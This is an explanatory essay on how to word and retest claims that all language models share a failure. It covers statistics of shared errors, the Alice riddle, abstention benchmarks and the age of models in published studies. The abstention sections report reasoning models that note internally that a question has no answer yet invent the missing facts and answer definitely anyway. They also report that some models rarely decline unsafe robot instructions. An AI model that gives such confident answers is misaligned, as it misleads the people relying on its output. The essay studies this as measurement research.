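On most hard benchmarks, every model in the panel fails a few of the same questions, even after experts have removed the faulty ones. A count of these questions supports only a claim about how the tested models perform on similar questions. Concluding that language models in general can't answer such questions also requires an argument about why the tested models fail.

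### How precisely a test can measure β

If all models in the panel fail the same *K* of *n* questions, the estimated all-wrong rate β is K/n (3 of 100 for *BrainBench*). Because *K* is usually small, the standard margin of error is unreliable, so Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is called exact because it is computed directly from the binomial distribution. Its lower end is the β at which *K* or more shared failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the β at which *K* or fewer would. For *BrainBench*, the interval runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the panel has no shared failures, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or 3.6% for 100 questions.

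The interval treats the questions as a random sample from a larger pool and the models as fixed, so the *BrainBench* interval holds only for the eight models tested, on similar questions. If a benchmark's authors kept questions because models failed them, the interval doesn't hold even for the models tested.

Chen proves that the correlation between two models' errors, which researchers often report for each pair of models, is not a substitute for β. The table presents the proof's example as two panels of three models (X, Y and Z), with four questions per panel.

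| Question | Models that fail in the first panel | Models that fail in the second panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | X |
| 2 | X and Y | Y |
| 3 | X and Z | Z |
| 4 | Y and Z | X, Y and Z |

In both panels, every model fails two questions and every pair of models fails exactly one question together, so all the pairwise correlations are identical. But β is 0% in the first panel and 25% in the second, so the only way to find it is to count the questions that every model misses.

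### Why small or weak panels overstate shared failure

Some questions in that count defeat the panel only because too few models tried them. Chen's common-shock model separates these from the rest. Suppose that a share π of the questions truly defeats every model, and that on each of the others a model errs with probability α, independently of the other models. A panel of *m* models then has an expected all-wrong rate of:

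β(m) = π + (1 − π)α^m

The second term is bad luck, and it shrinks as the panel grows. The table shows β when π is 5%.

| Models in the panel | Weak models (α = 0.9) | Middling models (α = 0.5) | Strong models (α = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 53% | 34% |
| 5 | 61% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| 10 | 38% | 5.1% | 5.0% |
| 20 | 17% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The share of questions that every tested model misses is 61% with five weak models, about twelve times the true share, and almost exactly right with five strong ones. Replacing one of the five weak models with a strong one that errs only 20% of the time lowers the share to about 17%, roughly the same as with twenty weak models. This is another reason to test the strongest models first.

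In principle, one can work backwards to π. β(1) is the models' average error rate, β(2) is the average share of questions that both members of a pair miss, and β(3) is the same for groups of three. The formula then gives:

α = (β(2) − β(3)) / (β(1) − β(2)), and π = (β(1) − α) / (1 − α)

With weak models, this estimate is too imprecise to be useful, because the last step divides by 1 − α. An error of one percentage point in β(1) moves π by ten points when α is 0.9, but by only 1.4 points when α is 0.3.

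A cruder check is usually better. The researcher computes β for many random subsets of the panel, from two models up to the full set, and plots the average β at each size. If β is still falling as the subsets approach the full panel, some of the remaining shared failures are probably due to chance.

A flat curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because questions don't divide into impossible ones and ordinary ones. Suppose 5% of questions are impossible for every model, another 10% are so hard that each model fails them 97% of the time, and the rest are fairly easy. With 20 models, β would be about 10%, twice the true share of impossible questions. With 67 models, it would still be about 6%.

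### Chen's measurements on up to 67 models

Chen wanted to know how much a company could gain by combining models. A system that always returns one of its models' answers can't be right when all of them are wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − β, where β is the share of questions they all get wrong. The study is also the largest recent attempt to measure β.

| Test | Models | Questions that all models missed | β | 95% interval |
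|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0% to 8.1% |
| MATH, hardest level | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3% to 7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6% to 17.6% |
| GPQA Diamond, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | 0% to 2.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2% to 22.0% |

A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations on MATH-500 predicts that all 67 models would miss about 7 problems in common, but they missed 17. The prediction is right by construction for two models, and the gap grows steadily as more models are added. Chen takes this as a sign that some problems cause every model to fail at once.

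That may be correct, but wrong answer keys or faulty answer matching would produce the same result. The best of the 67 models scored only 83.6% on these problems, although the pool included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results, GPT-4.1, a much older standard model, scored 87.6% on MATH-500. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Chen's 330 problems are only those for which every model had a usable result. Still, it would be surprising if the best models of mid-2026 were worse at school competition problems than GPT-4.1. Output limits or strict answer matching probably lowered the scores, even after Chen corrected the extraction fault described earlier. The harder set of MATH problems also has a slightly lower β, which is odd, but the intervals overlap too much to support a conclusion. Reading the strongest models' replies to the 17 problems would take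 an afternoon and settle most of these questions.

Chen left out pure reasoning variants so that replies would fit within the token limits. Some of the remaining models still reason before answering, so the panel isn't limited to standard models. A reasoning model at its highest effort might well solve some of the 17.

The programming result is less likely to come from faults in the benchmark. Chen kept only problems whose published reference solution passed the grader, which excluded 77 of 140, so all five problems that every model failed had a solution the grader would accept. Chen also allowed three times the official time limit because the models wrote in a slower language. But with only five shared failures, the true rate of shared failure could be anywhere from under 3% to almost 18%.

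#### One set of science questions in two formats

Every question in the multiple-choice version of GPQA Diamond was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. Chen left out the runs of the newest reasoning models, which were incomplete because the budget ran out. Leaving them out can't have hidden any shared failures, since adding models to a panel can't raise β.

However, finding no question that every model missed is weak evidence that the models could answer the questions. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would miss a given question would be about one in three million. Models all miss a multiple-choice question mainly when they favor the same wrong option.

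Chen then removed the options and had five language models judge the free-text answers by majority vote. All 18 models now failed the same 10 of 79 questions. That count rose to 19 when a correct mark required all five judges to agree, and fell to 3 when it required only one. So β ranges from 4% to 24% depending on the judging rule, before allowing for sampling error.

Chen concludes that the format determines whether models fail together. The direction of the effect is convincing, because β stayed above zero under every judging rule, but its size is less certain. The multiple-choice run had 52 models and the free-response run had 18, with only 11 in both, and a smaller panel has a higher β even if nothing else changes. However, the true free-response rate may be above 12.7%, because 51 of the 130 questions were dropped when at least one model gave no usable answer, and those questions were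 harder than average.

Free response is the better format for testing whether all models share a failure. If the questions have to be multiple choice, reordering the options, as Ali did, guards against lucky guesses.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models' errors are correlated even on questions that aren't impossible, although the common-shock formula assumes they are independent there. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong options at random. Across 349 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

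Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, including those from different companies. In the HELM data, the fitted agreement between two models from different companies is about 60% if both have average accuracy and about 74% if both are one standard deviation above average.

One likely reason is that, as shown earlier, wrong answer keys account for a larger share of errors as models improve. Unusually tempting wrong options probably do too. Kim and colleagues don't separate errors with these causes from errors caused by shared training data or methods.

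When models' errors are correlated, a panel has fewer independent models than its size suggests. If twenty weak models are really five groups of four near-copies, their β is 61% rather than 17%. Company names don't reliably show which models are near-copies. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from Writer, a different company, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, with no public link between the two.

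Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' replies compress together than separately. Text with shared patterns compresses better, so a large saving suggests that two models write in similar ways. When they controlled for meaning and ability, they found that pairs that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers on all ten groups of test questions. The average correlation was only −0.22, so the measure is a rough aid, but it could help a researcher choose between two otherwise similar models for the last place in a panel.

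### From the tested models to untested ones

Even with a large, varied panel, a sound test and a flat β curve, the result covers only the kinds of models in the panel. The nine standard models that failed the disguised planning problems had a β of at least 98.8%. Fitting the common-shock formula to them would have put π near 99%, but o1-preview then solved more than half of the problems. The arithmetic would have been correct, but π describes the population the models came from, which contained no reasoning models.

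To conclude that a failure extends to models trained differently, a researcher needs to identify a cause that those models would share. Different causes would affect different groups of models, and researchers can test most of these causes directly.

| Supposed cause | Models that should share the failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Too few consecutive steps of computation | Any transformer that answers immediately | Let the same model write out its steps |
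| Training that rewards only a definite final answer | Models trained with that kind of reward | Change the reward and train again |
| Gaps in the training text | Models trained on similar text | Train on examples, then test on a new variant |
| Text split into tokens instead of letters | Models that read tokens | Put spaces between the letters |

#### What transformers can compute

The first cause in the table has the strongest theoretical support. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at the same time. A longer input therefore gets more parallel computation but no more consecutive steps.

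*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which contains what circuits of a fixed depth can compute. The proof assumes that the model's numerical precision grows only logarithmically with the length of the input. If a widely believed conjecture holds, tracking five cups through arbitrarily many swaps is outside this class, so no such transformer can do it, whatever its training.

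Writing out intermediate steps removes the limit. Each new token is fed back through all the layers, so the model can record the order of the cups after every swap and then work out only the next one. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) proves that a number of steps proportional to the input's length is enough for problems like the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

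This theory supports a claim of universal failure only for models that answer without reasoning first, and only on long enough inputs. A large model with many layers may easily solve a benchmark with ten swaps per question. Reasoning models can avoid the predicted failure, so the theory doesn't support the claim that all language models share a weakness. The theorems also describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting. Models kept making mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi even though the theory allows them to solve it.

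Failures that persist in reasoning models are therefore the most interesting candidates. Researchers have proposed two well-known ones, failures on a family riddle and on unanswerable questions.

### The Alice in Wonderland problem

In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) asked models a question that most adults can answer: if a girl called Alice has N brothers and M sisters, how many sisters does one of her brothers have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is a sister too. They used four versions of the question with different small numbers and three styles of prompt, and ran each combination at least 30 times.

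Most models were right less than 20% of the time. GPT-4o did best at 65%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 43%. Scores also varied widely between versions of the problem. GPT-4 almost always succeeded with four brothers and one sister, and almost always failed with one brother and four sisters.

The best part of the study is its controls, in which the researchers used nearly the same wording to ask how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, and how many girls there are in total. Models that had never solved the original problem answered these questions almost perfectly. So they could read the question, add the numbers and work out that Alice is a girl, but they still failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

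*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) attributes this failure to the models' architecture. It argues that models can't reliably switch from Alice's point of view to her brother's, and fall back on memorised patterns. Its evidence includes AIW+, a harder version about counting cousins, on which it reports scores close to zero "even for the most capable models".

That was already out of date, because a later version of the study by Nezhurina and colleagues includes reasoning models, and o1-preview solved AIW+ nearly every time. Since o1-preview is a transformer, the transformer architecture can't explain why the other models failed.

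| Problem | o1-preview | Other reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Near 100% on every version | o1-mini varied between versions |
| AIW+ (cousins) | Near 100% on every version | o1-mini was near zero on most versions |
| Friends instead of siblings | Consistently high | DeepSeek-R1 ranged from 20% to nearly 100% |
| Two linked circles of colleagues | Under 60% to over 80% | o3-mini ranged from under 10% to over 90% |

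When only the numbers in the question changed, the scores of DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini swung far too much for chance to explain. I'm less convinced by o1-preview's result on the circles of colleagues question, which Nezhurina et al. take as evidence that even the strongest model lacked robustness. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each version correctly and gets 30 attempts at each, its best and worst scores on six versions will typically differ by about 21 points by chance.

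They combine accuracy and consistency in one score. With *p* as a model's average success rate over *K* versions, and *x* as each version's share of its total successes:

R = p × (−Σ x ln x) / ln K

A model that always solves one of four versions and never the others gets an R of 0, while a model that solves each version a quarter of the time gets an R of 0.25, although both average 25%. Over four types of problem, excluding the original, o1-preview scored 0.9 and every other model compared scored below 0.5.

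A pass on the original question now proves little, because the question has been public since 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released shortly afterwards, solved three of the four original versions every time but did much worse on a close variant about Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues reproduced this pattern by training a small Llama model on the original question. The model then answered that question almost perfectly but still did poorly on the variant.

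The riddle therefore separated stronger models from weaker ones as soon as the panel included a strong reasoning model, and failing it was never common to all models. Inconsistency, however, did extend to most early reasoning models. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found the same inconsistency in models trained on the written reasoning of other models. The mid-sized ones easily beat the largest standard models on these problems, but still made errors when the problems were changed in trivial ways.

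There seem to be no published results for the flagship models of 2026. Song and colleagues still listed the riddle among reasoning failures in February 2026, but their example comes from the 2024 study. Testing a current model on six versions of each of three variants, with 30 attempts per version, would take only 540 short replies. Until someone does that, the riddle is evidence only about models up to early 2025.

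### Questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer. The benchmark draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets, along with answerable ones. Its main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model declines to give a definite answer.

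Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training made models worse at abstaining from unanswerable questions. They compared two reasoning models with the standard models they were built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the other was s1.1, built on Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some expressed doubt in their chain of thought but still gave a definite answer.

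These pairs are well matched, but there are only two, and both reasoning models learned from examples of reasoning rather than by reinforcement learning. The study also has some evidence on reinforcement learning. The developers of the Tülu 3 series released a copy of the model after each stage of training, and abstention dropped after the reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded checkable answers. A tight limit on reasoning is unlikely to be the cause, because giving s1.1 more tokens raised its accuracy but left its abstention unchanged or worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort levels were mixed. The language model that judged the replies agreed with people 88% of the time.

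Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a medical set, and the order of the models changed from one dataset to the next, so the failure was not uniform. The study also doesn't report how many questions all the models got wrong, which is the figure needed to show that they share a failure.

#### Training as the likely cause

Later work on small open models supports the finding and helps explain it. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared six more pairs of standard and reasoning models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt warned that information might be missing, and each model could write up to 10,000 tokens. The standard versions were better at abstaining than at answering, while the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining. All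 the reasoning models also abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison study.

The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their chain of thought, then kept reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but do not report it.

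Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four reasoning models with a new reward that penalised reasoning that continued after the model had worked out whether anything was missing. Abstention improved by 14.7% on average, the chains of thought became 44% shorter, and the models still answered ordinary questions well. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with their style. Even so, the failure shrank without a change in architecture, so training explains it much better than a limit of language models does.

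If rewarding only definite answers in training causes the failure, it should appear in models trained that way and fade in models whose developers reward admitting that a question has no definite answer. Results on newer models should then differ between companies.

#### Results on newer models

The models do differ. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists recall for three newer models on mathematics problems with missing facts in *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026). Its *Abstention on AbstentionBench FreshQA* (2026) covers facts that have changed since training, and its *Abstention on AbstentionBench BB Known Unk* (2026) covers things nobody knows.

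| Unanswerable questions | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with missing facts | 67.9% | 62.3% | 62.3% |
| Facts that have changed | 35.7% | 73.2% | 19.6% |
| Things nobody knows | 95.7% | 100% | 82.6% |

These figures are second-hand, and the percentages are consistent with samples of only about 20 to 60 questions. The differences in the first row could easily be luck, but the gap between 73.2% and 19.6% on changed facts is too large for chance to explain.

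A test of plausible-sounding nonsense gives a similar picture. BullshitBench has 100 questions such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports, GPT-5.5 pushed back on about 45% of them and GPT-5.5 Pro on about 35%, while Claude models led the ranking. (With 100 questions, the gap between the two GPT models may be chance.)

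High abstention can also be misleading. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with the option to abstain, then replaced the correct answer with another wrong one. ChatGPT Astra abstained on about 74% of the questions with no correct answer, which looks excellent on its own, but it also abstained on 63% of the questions that had one. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained when a correct answer was available, and hardly ever when it wasn't.

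The change in abstention is the better measure here, and it was small for every model, between 1.5 and 11.1 percentage points. This is closer to a shared failure than any of the AbstentionBench results. But ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 changed the most, by about 11 points each, and only their changes were statistically significant, so the test may be starting to separate the strongest models from the rest.

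There is some evidence that extra reasoning still hurts performance in a large recent model. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) gave six models pictures and instructions for a robot, including some instructions it could not safely follow as given. GPT-5.4 abstained less often at higher reasoning levels. When an instruction could refer to more than one object, the six models abstained only 2.6% of the time. However, a person asked to fetch "the cup" from a table with two cups might also just pick one.

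Failing to abstain is no longer a good example of a weakness that all models share, because the models differ too much in these results. The narrower claim that reasoning training reduces abstention is well supported for open models of up to 70 billion parameters, but only weakly for flagships. A researcher could test it properly by running several flagships from different developers on AbstentionBench with reasoning on and off, and comparing how often each abstains on answerable and unanswerable versions of the same questions.

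## Wording the claim and retesting it on new models

The evidence that reasoning training reduces abstention covers open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and a careful author would state that limit in the same sentence as the finding. Most claims about failure need similar limits. The table gives the broadest claim that each kind of panel can support, with an example sentence for each that uses invented models and scores.

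| Panel | Widest claim | Model sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models only | These standard models fail | "In November 2026, eight standard models from four developers, run without tools, each solved under 5% of our 200 puzzles. We tested no reasoning models." |
| Matched pairs added | Reasoning helps these pairs by a stated amount | "In November 2026, turning reasoning on raised Model X (version 3.1) from 4% to 31%, with a limit of 32,000 tokens per reply." |
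| Strongest current models added | All the tested models share the failure at this date | "On 1 December 2026, all 16 entries, including three developers' flagships at their highest effort, failed the same 12 of 200 puzzles in ten attempts each." |
| Broad panel with a known mechanism | Untested models with the same cause will probably fail too | "On 1 December 2026, no model could track five cups through 1,000 swaps when it had to answer immediately. We expect other transformers to fail under this condition, because they have a fixed number of consecutive steps." |

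The rows apply only after the author has ruled out faults in the test. The last row is the only one with a prediction about untested models, and it includes the condition under which that prediction holds.

"Did not" is usually better wording than "cannot", because ten failed attempts at a question are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt. Even the third sentence therefore doesn't show that the models are incapable of solving those 12 puzzles. The limits also belong in the abstract, because many readers read only that.

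The phrase "shared across architectures" in *BrainBench*, for example, would be safer as "missed in every run by all eight Claude and GPT models we tested in early 2026". The narrower claim is less striking, but it will still be true after a new model answers the questions correctly.

### How far practice falls short

Published papers are rarely this careful. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched 112,303 records and kept 18,574 papers that test named language models on practical tasks, mostly in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. A language model classified the papers, and the researchers checked its labels against human ones for 231 of them. They then compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one publicly available at the time.

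The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best available model on Epoch's capability scale. The best available models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so this gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The gap depends heavily on when the models were tested, and only 18.4% of the full texts gave a date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, or a little over three months of progress. Authors who record the date may also choose their models more carefully, so the typical gap in the other papers could well be larger. The median gap was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning, the field closest to reasoning benchmarks,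 compared with 12.63 in education.

The wording of the papers' claims is a bigger problem than the age of the models they tested. An estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew a conclusion about "AI" or language models as a class, and the odds of doing so rose by 23% with each year of publication. Some of these conclusions may be justified, since the count includes claims based on a broad panel of flagship models as well as claims based on a single weak model.

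Of the 524 full texts that tested a model capable of reasoning, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. For the rest, readers can't tell whether the authors tested a reasoning model or, in effect, a standard one. Later analysis can recover that information only if the authors kept their logs.

Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist that covers the exact model version, access method, test date, reasoning mode and effort, tools, prompts, number of runs, and whether the conclusion matches the evidence. They suggest that journals reject without review any paper that omits any of three items: the exact version, the reasoning mode where one exists, and whether the claim is about the best models, the models people commonly use, or one price tier. Reporting these three would take about two sentences in a methods section. The checklist's separate specification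 instead requires the version and the test date. A benchmark author should report the test date along with the other three items, because a claim that models share a failure is unclear without a date.

The checklist improves reporting, but it doesn't require a varied panel of models. An author could fill in every item accurately for eight similar standard models.

### Why studies of model age give different figures

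Two other studies from 2026 measured how old the tested models were. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 records of medical research on language models and could calculate a lag for 5,775. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in mid-2026. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications in many fields and found a median model age of 15.6 months. In 2026, 97% of the publications whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor's release.

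These figures measure different things. For example, a paper published in March 2026 might report tests run in September 2025 on a model from January 2025. Its abstract might name only the model's family, which gained a new version in December 2025.

| Measure | Lag for this paper |
|---|---|
| Gabashvili: age of the newest tested model at publication | 14 months |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues: age of the newest named family at publication | Probably 1 quarter |
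| Gringras and Salahshoor: distance in ability from the best model at the time of testing | 0 points, if the model still led in September |

The second entry includes the word "probably" because Bin Tareaf and colleagues seem to assume that each study used the latest release in its model family. When they assumed the earliest release instead, the rise in lag doubled. Studies naming GPT-4 had a median lag of one quarter, but a large group naming GPT-3.5 or simply "ChatGPT" had a median lag of two years, which pulled the average up.

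The choice of average also matters, because a few very old models raise the mean. Among the health-related publications Gabashvili analyzed, the median model age was 14.2 months and the mean was 16.0. A separate medical analysis by Kim, Landman and Sundaram, which Gabashvili cites, used a similar definition and found almost the same values, 14.2 and 15.7 months.

Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. In the journal articles with usable dates, the model was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Of the articles published after the model's successor was released, 80.6% had also been submitted after that release.

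Bin Tareaf and colleagues also found that randomised trials tested models more than a year older than those in other studies. They attribute this to the choice of model rather than slow research, because among studies of model families still in development, trials were no further behind than other studies. This evidence is fairly weak because it comes from only 22 trials, and the measure treats every study as if it used the latest release in its model family, which would hide a trial's use of an old version.

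### What an old model does and doesn't show

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that a conclusion isn't necessarily wrong just because the models tested were behind the frontier. They didn't rerun any of the papers' tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would be reversed if newer models were tested. Gabashvili likewise points out that a model's successor may do no better on the same task. Older models can also be the right choice, for example when researchers want to replicate an earlier result or when the public still uses them.

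Cost and access may explain some of the gap, though neither study measured their effect. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that research funders should pay for access to current models, since otherwise a few well-funded groups may do most of the informative testing. A researcher who can afford only old models can still publish a sound result by limiting the claim to the models tested.

### The case against understating what models can do

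*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022) argued that researchers often play down the successes of language technology, partly in reaction to hype. One example is a 2017 study showing that misleading additions to the text in SQuAD, a reading test, fooled the best systems of the time. The strongest of them scored 39 on one of the altered sets, while XLNet, from 2019, scored 69. Papers published after XLNet still cited the 2017 result as a failing of current systems.

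Bowman also sampled ten papers at random from a 2021 conference track on analysing models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five covered only BERT, a 2018 model. This matters because BERT did slightly worse than chance on one test of commonsense reasoning, while DeBERTa, a newer model with nearly the same interface, scored 96%. Many of the ten teams could probably have added DeBERTa with little extra work.

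Bowman thinks such understatement does harm in two ways. A company that sees its system working well will distrust researchers who call it incapable, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. Society will also be poorly prepared for powerful systems if experts keep underestimating current ones. Bowman therefore asks anyone who reports a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it or a similar model.

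One objection is that overstatement may do more damage than understatement, since companies reach far more people than academics do. Bowman agrees that hype is a serious problem but sees no conflict, because the same standards of evidence would reduce both. Another objection is that careful analysis takes time, and older models make it easier to reproduce known effects. Bowman accepts this too, and asks mainly that authors say which model they used.

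The diagnosis is easier to challenge. Authors have a simpler motive for making existing systems look bad, which is to make their own new method look better. The *Frontier Lag* audit also tested whether papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones, and found no sign that they did. The estimated difference was −0.29 points (95% interval −0.79 to +0.20). On this evidence, the literature is out of date about successes as well as failures, so deliberate pessimism is a poor explanation for the lag. The result doesn't rule out pessimistic wording, which was Bowman's main complaint.

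Bowman applies the rule only to failures, arguing that developers deliberately carry successes over into new models. This is mostly right, but the studies of abstention found that reasoning training made some models worse at declining unanswerable questions, so old successes may need retesting too.

### A panel of reasoning models also goes out of date

A test on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad showed that a panel of reasoning models can go out of date within weeks. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested reasoning models on the contest's six problems within hours of the problems' release, so that leaked answers could not help. Each problem requires a full proof and is worth 7 points. Every model made four attempts at each problem, and two experts marked every proof.

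| Model | Average score out of 42 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| **First panel** | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 (original) | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| Gemini Flash-Thinking | 1.8 | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 | 1.5 | 3.6% |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 2.9% |
| o3-mini | 0.9 | 2.1% |
| **Added later** | | |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 4.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 19.0% |
| o3 | 9.1 | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 30.0% |

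The first panel had six reasoning models from five developers, so it met the most obvious requirement for a test of reasoning. All six scored below 5%, a clear floor effect. From those scores alone, it would have been reasonable to conclude that reasoning models in general could not write olympiad proofs.

Four of the five later models scored 19% to 30%. The current version of the paper still concludes that language models are "far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". That described the 11 models fairly, but Petrov and colleagues also suggested a cause, that training methods like the one DeepSeek used for R1 may be insufficient. The May version of R1 scored six times as high as the original. DeepSeek may have changed other things too, but the result shows the risk of inferring a training method's limits from one model.

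Some of the rise could come from leaked solutions, since o3, o4-mini and the new R1 came out after the problems were public. Leaks can't explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's score, because Google had released that model before then. The judges also knew they were marking the later models, which might have slightly affected the scores they gave.

Nearly all the points the models scored came from problems 1 and 4, the easiest two. No model averaged more than 0.6 out of 7 on any of the other four. So the results from later models showed that the test could separate reasoning models, but all of the models still did poorly on those four problems.

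That failure probably didn't last long either. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) cites a July 2025 Google DeepMind announcement that an advanced version of Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Those problems were different but similarly difficult, and they also required proofs.

By late 2026, AI could solve problems far harder than those in school math contests. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results.

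A claim about the first panel could have remained true if it had said only that six named reasoning models each scored under 5% on the 2025 contest in March 2025. It would have needed to give exact versions, since the name "DeepSeek-R1" covers both an older model that scored 4.8% and a newer one that scored 30%. A larger budget would not have helped much in choosing the models, since the tests of o1-pro cost $228 and those of the new R1 cost $0.91.

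Trends can go out of date, as scores can. In 2022 the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered money for tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones, and 11 tasks won. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, then tested models with up to 540 billion parameters, trained with about five times as much computation as those in the contest. Performance kept falling on only four of the 11 tasks. On six others it fell at first and then recovered in the largest models. Even a clear downward trend across many sizes was therefore weak evidence about models outside that range.

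### Keeping the claim up to date

Retesting is much easier if researchers publish the result for every question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that this should be standard practice. It introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million replies from 444 models to over 160,000 questions. Each record includes the original question, the exact input the model received, the model's settings, its reply and the score. With these records, a later researcher can add a new model to an old panel and recalculate the all-wrong rate, β. This can't be done from published totals alone, which is why β for the 2024 planning test can only be placed between 27% and 47%.

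Question-level data can also show that a test measures the wrong thing. One part of bAbI, an older test, is meant to test deduction. For example, a model is told that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of mice, and it has to name the animal Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped 1,000 of these questions by which models got them right, one group contained only questions whose answer was "sheep", and another almost only questions whose answer was "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animals each model tended to name.

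The main objection to publishing is that developers may train on the questions, deliberately or not. The paper argues that authors can hold some questions back, restrict access to them, or publish them after a delay. It also argues that known questions are easier for developers to filter out of training data, though this helps only if developers want to filter them. The extra work for authors is mostly converting, checking and uploading replies that the models have already produced.

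#### Holding questions back

The simplest way to detect leaks is to split the questions at random before publication and keep one part private. Suppose a new model scores 70% on 200 public questions and 50% on 100 private ones. The 95% interval for the difference is about 8 to 32 points, so a leak is a likely explanation. A gap of less than about 12 points could easily be chance. Testing a model that predates publication on both parts helps check whether the private questions happen to be harder.

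Private questions don't stay private indefinitely, because testing a closed model means sending them to its developer. It is safer to divide them into several batches and use a new one for each major retest. Authors can also publish the scores but withhold the models' replies, which often reveal the question.

#### When to rerun the test

Any of these events is a good reason for a new run:

- A developer covered by the claim releases a new flagship, or a new version under an old name.
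- A new type of training or architecture appears, as reasoning models did in September 2024.
- Someone reports a repeatable pass on a question that every model had failed.
- An expert finds a fault in a question, an answer key or the scoring program.
- Six months go by without any of the above.

The six-month figure is a judgement. In the *Frontier Lag* audit, models one major generation apart differed by about 12 points on Epoch's scale, or roughly a year of progress at the recent rate. The olympiad result shows that even six months can be too long when progress is fast.

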